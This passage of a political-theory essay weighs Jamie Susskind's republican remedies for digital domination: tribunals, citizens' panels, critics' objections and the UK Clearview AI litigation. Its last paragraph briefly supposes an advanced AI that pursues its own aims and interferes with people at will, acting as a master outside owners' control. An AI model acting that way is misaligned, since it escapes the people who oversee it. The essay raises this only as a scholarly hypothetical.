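However, the body cannot impose a binding settlement. If a user wins and the platform still refuses to restore her post, she has to go to court or hope that a regulator takes an interest. This is some improvement on Facebook's 2012 votes, because an outsider now examines the decision and the law obliges the platform to take part. But the company still decides whether to act on the result. On the republican view, that is a serious flaw even if platforms comply nearly every time. A defender of the Act could answer that a quick,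 cheap opinion is worth more to most users than a binding judgment that takes two years. This is a fair point about posts, which lose their value quickly, but less so about an account that someone depends on for a living.

Independence is a further concern. Helberger (2025), in *The rise of technology courts*, concludes that technology companies' new methods of adjudication are more efficient and accessible but raise fundamental questions about legitimacy, transparency and independence. The European bodies have public certification, unlike Facebook's Oversight Board, but one of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, started with a grant from the trust that funds the Oversight Board. That trust got its money from Facebook's parent company.

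These bodies deal with what online platforms do to users' content and accounts, so the rejected applicant could not use them to challenge how an insurer picks its staff. The tech tribunal would give her a way to do so.

### Panels of citizens

Susskind also wants to involve ordinary people in decisions about technology through deliberative mini-publics. A mini-public might have five members or 500, and sit for a weekend or for six months. Like a jury, it studies one matter and then disbands. The organisers give the members information and set rules of discussion that allow everyone to speak and encourage agreement. Susskind prefers this to a referendum, in which people talk past each other and their votes are then counted. He suggests that a panel could examine a merger between technology companies, a matter that lawyers and officials now decide in private. It could also consider which facts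 about a person hiring software may use, which would give the tribunal some of the guidance it would otherwise lack.

The panels' powers are uncertain. According to Wineberg, they could require new laws, call referendums and ban practices. Susskind told Bristol Ideas that they would supplement the legislature, not replace it. Both arrangements pose problems for a republican. A panel with the power to ban practices would be hard to hold to account, because voters cannot remove a panel that has already disbanded. A panel that only advises depends on politicians being willing to listen.

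In Mishcon de Reya's *In conversation with Jamie Susskind* (2022), an audience member asked whether panel members would be anonymous. Susskind thought that some anonymity might protect them from bribery, and that trying to influence them should probably be an offence, but he said he had not given much thought to the overall legal framework. That framework matters because technology companies would have a lot of money at stake in some of the panels' decisions.

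Cohen doubts that ordinary citizens on the panels would be competent to decide questions such as the taxation of data processing. The best-known evidence on the other side is from Ireland, where an assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017. They heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners, and recommended a much more liberal law than the country had. A parliamentary committee then considered the question, and in May 2018 about two thirds of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

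The Irish case shows that ordinary people can handle a subject involving difficult law and medicine. Abortion is above all a moral question, so the case is encouraging for other moral questions, such as whether an employer may hold someone's typing against her. It is weaker evidence about data taxes, on which few people start with any view. Cohen may well be right about tax design, unless the panel considers only the tax's purpose and leaves the drafting to specialists.

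Governments vary in how closely they follow a panel's advice. A later Irish assembly recommended changes to the constitution's provisions on family and care. The government proposed weaker wording on care than the assembly had wanted, and voters rejected both resulting amendments by large majorities in March 2024. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", but later dropped or weakened many of them. Susskind says that mini-publics are highly successful with thorny problems. That may be true of the quality of their judgements, but governments can still ignore them. A law could make this harder, for example by requiring the government to publish its reasons for rejecting a recommendation and to hold a vote in parliament.

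## Where critics disagree with Susskind

John Naughton, a technology columnist for the Observer, and Adam Cohen welcomed the book for offering remedies as well as complaints, though Cohen doubted some of the remedies. Khoo thought the proposals sensible but familiar, and would not recommend the book as a starting point on digital technology and democracy. She prefers Safiya Noble's work on racism in search engines and Shoshana Zuboff's on surveillance capitalism.

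The more searching criticism comes from theorists who share Susskind's dislike of unaccountable power. They disagree with him about whose values should govern an algorithm, whether making owners answerable is enough, how far national law can reach, and whether software itself can dominate people.

### Whose morals an algorithm should follow

Susskind would require an algorithm to be technically sound and consistent with the community's moral standards. Hamilton points out that the second requirement is democratic rather than republican. Pettit values democracy because it protects people from domination. Susskind seems to put democracy ahead of freedom from domination, since he makes the survival of the democratic state his most basic goal and judges whether algorithms are acceptable by the community's morals.

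Suppose a lender's software gives lower scores to people who have lived at many addresses. The number of addresses predicts defaults fairly well, so the software is technically sound. It also shuts most Travellers out of borrowing, and the majority, who dislike Travellers, see nothing wrong with that. The software then passes both parts of Susskind's test, and the lender has to answer for it only to people who are content with the result.

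As Susskind words it, the domination principle is aimed at the unaccountable power that comes with digital technology, but the Travellers' problem is the majority. Pettit's own theory goes further. As Sparks and Jayaram (2022) explain in *Rule by Automation*, he doesn't think equal votes are enough. Individuals and groups must also be able to contest public decisions, and those decisions must rest on reasons that all citizens can accept, which rules out a dislike of Travellers. If Susskind means domination in this fuller sense, his principle protects the borrowers, but it also overrules the second half of his test.

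Parsimony stops the state from taking too much power for itself, so it helps less in this case, where the state has merely declined to intervene and where even a very small state can leave a minority completely exposed.

A rejected borrower could also use the rights of challenge that Susskind proposes to take her case to a tech tribunal. If the tribunal judges the decision only by what the community thinks, she will lose again. She needs it to apply rights that a majority cannot easily vote away, such as a constitutional guarantee against discrimination. Susskind writes for countries with the rule of law, and most of them have similar protections. In Britain, though, Parliament can repeal such protections by an ordinary vote.

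Hamilton's objection succeeds against the test as Susskind worded it. Susskind could probably meet it by adding a third condition, that no algorithm may rely on a reason that the people it disadvantages could not be expected to accept. Judges would then sometimes overrule the public on moral questions, which Susskind wanted the public to answer. He has a better defence for putting the survival of the democratic state first. It may come first only in order, not in importance, because without courts and a legislature nobody could protect the Travellers or anyone else.

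### Whether accountable owners are enough

*A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination* (Hoeksema 2025) starts close to Susskind, with Musk's purchase of Twitter. In December 2022 Musk asked users whether he should step down as head of the company, and promised to abide by the result. Of the more than 17 million votes, 57.5% were for his departure, and he stepped down as chief executive the following May. But he still owned the company, so its users remained under his power.

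Susskind would say much the same. But Hoeksema thinks domination also lies in the economic and technical arrangements that put somebody in Musk's position. Investors accept years of losses while a platform grows, because network effects favour the biggest one. Drivers and online creators then depend on it for their income. Governments become dependent too, as when European states built Covid contact-tracing apps on a system from Apple and Google. Over time, people get used to these arrangements and stop thinking they could change them.

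This is structural domination, and republicans disagree about whether it exists. Hoeksema draws on two of them. Frank Lovett imagines an island whose slave masters all repent and sail away. The people they leave behind may still be malnourished, but Lovett says nobody dominates them any more. Alex Gourevitch considers workers who own no land, tools or capital. They can each leave a bad employer but have to work for some employer, and Gourevitch counts that as domination even if every boss behaves well. A driver who can choose between two ride-hailing apps is in a similar position.

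Hoeksema therefore expects little from consent or from rights to leave. He favours public service media and a digital commons, meaning platforms and infrastructure that communities own and govern. He offers this as an addition to the usual republican concern with powerful companies, not a replacement for it.

Susskind's programme is more structural than this contrast suggests. Antitrust law can block a merger or break up a company, and public standards bind whoever owns it next. But network effects may produce another dominant company after a break-up. Standards control how a company uses its infrastructure but not who owns it, and a government whose schools and hospitals run on one supplier's systems may hesitate to regulate that supplier firmly.

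A commons would need managers too. If nobody could remove or overrule them, they would be masters by the republican test, whatever the legal form of ownership. A government that paid for a news platform might also expect something in return, the danger the parsimony principle is meant to guard against.

Mastodon, an open-source social network that runs on many independent servers, suggests that each of the two programmes depends on the other. Its developers built it without asking a large platform's permission, but Hoeksema recounts that Twitter, under Musk, blocked links to it. A competition authority could forbid such blocking. A useful test would be a law that forced a dominant platform to let users take their contacts to a rival and keep in touch with friends who stayed. If people then moved freely, Susskind's tools would look adequate, but if they and their governments still depended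 on the same two or three companies, the case for common ownership would be much stronger.

Khoo argues that the theory neglects race, class and colonial history. Susskind praises the indignant spirit that Adam Ferguson, a philosopher of the Scottish Enlightenment, admired in republican citizens. Khoo answers that Ferguson's indignation helped imperial powers make sense of ruling their colonies. She also says that non-domination appeals to theorists who imagine oppression without having experienced it, and that poor and racialised people seeking liberation do not invoke it.

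This last claim is historically mistaken. Hamilton names Mary Wollstonecraft and Mary Astell among the early feminists who used republican ideas of freedom to challenge men's power, and American labour reformers used the same ideas to oppose wage labour in the nineteenth century. Ferguson's failings also do not show that a job applicant is wrong to object to an employer who does not have to answer to her.

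Khoo makes a stronger point in asking who ends up at whose mercy. In an example that Sparks and Jayaram retell, the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke imagines an armed mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower men and women alike, but only the men have effective protection from the law. Gädeke thinks this difference in standing, more than the gun, creates domination. Likewise, a right to go to a tribunal is worth less to someone who can't afford a day off work or doesn't expect officials to believe her.

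Susskind's certification tests would detect some of this, because they compare how software treats different racial groups. They would miss people who never applied or never complained. Once tribunals existed, one could check who used them. If poor and minority applicants received many of the bad decisions but brought few of the claims, Khoo would be right that formal accountability had failed them. Her alternative is the digital commons that civil society has been building for decades, from the Association for Progressive Communications, which activist networks formed in 1990, to open science and open education. These projects deserve support, but they would not help a woman whom an insurer's software has rejected for a job.

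### National law and global companies

Hamilton also objects that Susskind mostly leaves global governance aside. Susskind prefers national rules on principle because democracies disagree about matters such as hate speech, and a single global rulebook would have to override some countries' choices. He also expects national rules to place "an extra burden" on transnational companies. Hamilton instead thinks these companies can exploit the gaps between states' rules, and he calls for supranational institutions like the European Union.

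A defender of national rules can add that large markets often set standards for everybody else, because a company may find it cheaper to follow the strictest big market's rules everywhere than to run several versions of its product. A law can therefore protect people who had no part in making it, though on the democratic view of republican freedom they are still living under somebody else's rules.

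Some of Hamilton's cases show how much Susskind's restriction to democracies leaves out. Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and X censored posts before a Turkish election at the request of Turkey's leaders. National regulation doesn't protect people from abuse by their own government, and in the Turkish case the problem was that the government had too much control over the platform.

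Britain's dispute with Clearview AI is a better test, because it involves a functioning democracy trying to control a foreign company. Susskind is one of three barristers acting for the data protection regulator, and Clearview's three barristers come from the same chambers (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*). Barristers argue for their clients, so his role is not evidence of his own view of the law.

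Clearview is an American company whose software collects images of faces from the public internet. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) describes a database of tens of billions of images, each reduced to a set of numbers that represents the face. A client, typically a police force or security agency, uploads a photograph and gets back similar faces and related data. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that in May 2022 the regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice for collecting images of people in the UK.

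The argument since then has mostly been about whether Britain had any power to do this.

| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Fine and enforcement notice | Clearview appeals |
| 2023 | First-tier Tribunal | The regulator lacked jurisdiction |
| October 2025 | Upper Tribunal, UKUT 319 (AAC) of 2025 | The regulator had jurisdiction; the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal on the merits |
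| December 2025 | Permission to appeal | Granted to Clearview |
| 19–21 October 2026 | Court of Appeal hearing | No judgment by early December 2026 |

British and European data protection law applies to a foreign company if its use of data is related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the territory, and the Upper Tribunal read this test broadly. The judges held that automatically collecting and sorting data for possible later use can count as monitoring, even if no human being watches anyone. The law also covers a company that does not monitor people itself but whose work is related to its clients' monitoring. The judges also rejected Clearview's argument that its work for foreign police and security agencies put it outside the law altogether.

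Clearview is contesting all this in the Court of Appeal. It denies monitoring behaviour and says an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) explains how the grounds fit together, drawing on an account by Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator in the case. If the court finds that Clearview itself monitors people, the company loses. If not, the court has to decide whether the link to its clients' monitoring is enough and, if so, whether the clients' status as foreign states exempts the company.

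The Upper Tribunal's ruling supports Susskind because it allows a national regulator to pursue a company that has no base in the country and works for clients nobody in Britain elected. Privacy International's *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR* points out that otherwise security agencies could pass intrusive work to private companies beyond the law's reach. Republicans would have particular reason to fear that arrangement, since private and state power would shield each other from challenge.

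The delay in the Clearview case supports Hamilton. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* said that nearly three and a half years of litigation showed how hard it is to regulate global technology companies. A year later, the First-tier Tribunal still has to decide whether Clearview broke the law. Even if the regulator finally wins, it will still have to try to collect money from a company in the United States and check that the company has deleted the data. The size of Britain's market gives it little leverage either. Facebook would lose millions of users if it left the country, but Clearview doesn't need British customers to sell foreign police access to images of British people's faces.

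Hamilton's remedy may not have worked any better, however. The British law in this case derives from the GDPR, a supranational law, and regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview under the GDPR itself. Regulators still lack an agreement under which American courts would enforce their decisions. Such an agreement could leave each country's rules on privacy and speech as they are, so Susskind could accept it without giving up his case for national standards. If Clearview eventually pays and deletes the images, national law will have proved slow but sufficient. If it loses every appeal and carries on as before, Hamilton will have the stronger argument, at least for companies that don't need customers in the countries whose people they affect.

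### Whether software can be a master

Susskind assumes that people dominate others and that software is their instrument. Sparks and Jayaram start from a similar premise but draw a hopeful conclusion about governments replacing officials' discretion with automated rules. The police, for instance, may search people on "reasonable suspicion". Because that phrase is vague, someone stopped in the street depends heavily on the will of the officer in front of her, even if all citizens had an equal say in the law and could complain afterwards. An automated system has no will, so by Pettit's definition it cannot dominate her. Its decisions don't depend on mood, and she gains nothing by being deferential to it.

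Sparks and Jayaram accept the objection that the software carries out its designers' will in the case of a bank whose customers cannot challenge its lending algorithm. But they think automation reduces domination if the people's representatives introduce the system, citizens can contest its decisions, and it weighs only factors that everyone can accept. They add that even a system that merely transmits officials' wishes is better than case-by-case discretion, because officials must set the criteria in advance.

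This last argument works for a program that applies fixed, published criteria. It works less well if a supplier retrains the system every month, or if an AI model can give different answers to identical applications. In either case, people lose the supposed benefit of knowing in advance how the system will treat them.

Jonne Maas, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, is much less hopeful. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (2024), she looks beyond social media to what she calls "seemingly more innocent AI systems" in healthcare, finance, the courts and public administration, on which people depend for their basic liberties. If software wrongly denies a patient treatment, the patient may lose her health and then her chance of a job, with no way of holding anyone to account. Maas doesn't think explaining the decision would be enough, since a dictator could explain when and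 why he interferes with his subjects and still be a dictator. She also thinks consulting the public about the design isn't enough unless the law forces developers to act on what they hear.

The abstract describes domination as a relation between the AI and the person subject to it, which seems to contradict Sparks and Jayaram outright, but the paper also counts developers and deployers among the dominators. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, attributes domination to the developers' power over decisions, the opacity of the systems, and social structures that strengthen developers and weaken everyone else. On this reading, domination in both accounts depends on whether people can contest and control the systems. Sparks and Jayaram describe conditions under which people could do so, and Maas thinks present regulation does not meet them.

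Maas concludes that all citizens of modern digital societies are dominated. This is too sweeping, because the law differs so much between countries and between sectors such as health care and lending. One would have to check in each sector who can change the software, whether a patient or claimant can get a decision reversed, and how long that takes.

Maas also criticises Susskind by name. She says that he moves between online platforms and AI in core sectors without explaining coherently why AI in those sectors dominates, and that his remedies deal only with social media. She is wrong about the remedies, because his tribunals, certificates and professional duties would also apply to software used in hiring, lending and insurance. Her other criticism has some force, because network effects help to explain the power of platforms but not a hospital's power over its patients. Her appeal to basic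 liberties does explain that power, since patients depend on the hospital for treatment they need.

Susskind's focus on human controllers is practical because a tribunal could hold a hospital responsible without first deciding whether its software has a will. It is harder to apply when a hospital chose the system, a supplier trained it and neither foresaw its mistake. Susskind's rule that opacity is no defence would still give the patient somebody to claim against. But Sparks and Jayaram identify a loss that no claim can remedy. People can blame an official to her face, and because she can feel the blame, they have a little influence over how she treats them. Resenting a program gives them no such influence, and its designer is usually far away.

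In a footnote, Sparks and Jayaram set aside highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, which they considered a remote possibility in 2022. An AI system that pursued its own aims and could interfere with people at will might count as an agent, and so as a master, under Pettit's definition. Susskind did not design his remedies, which work through owners, for such a system.
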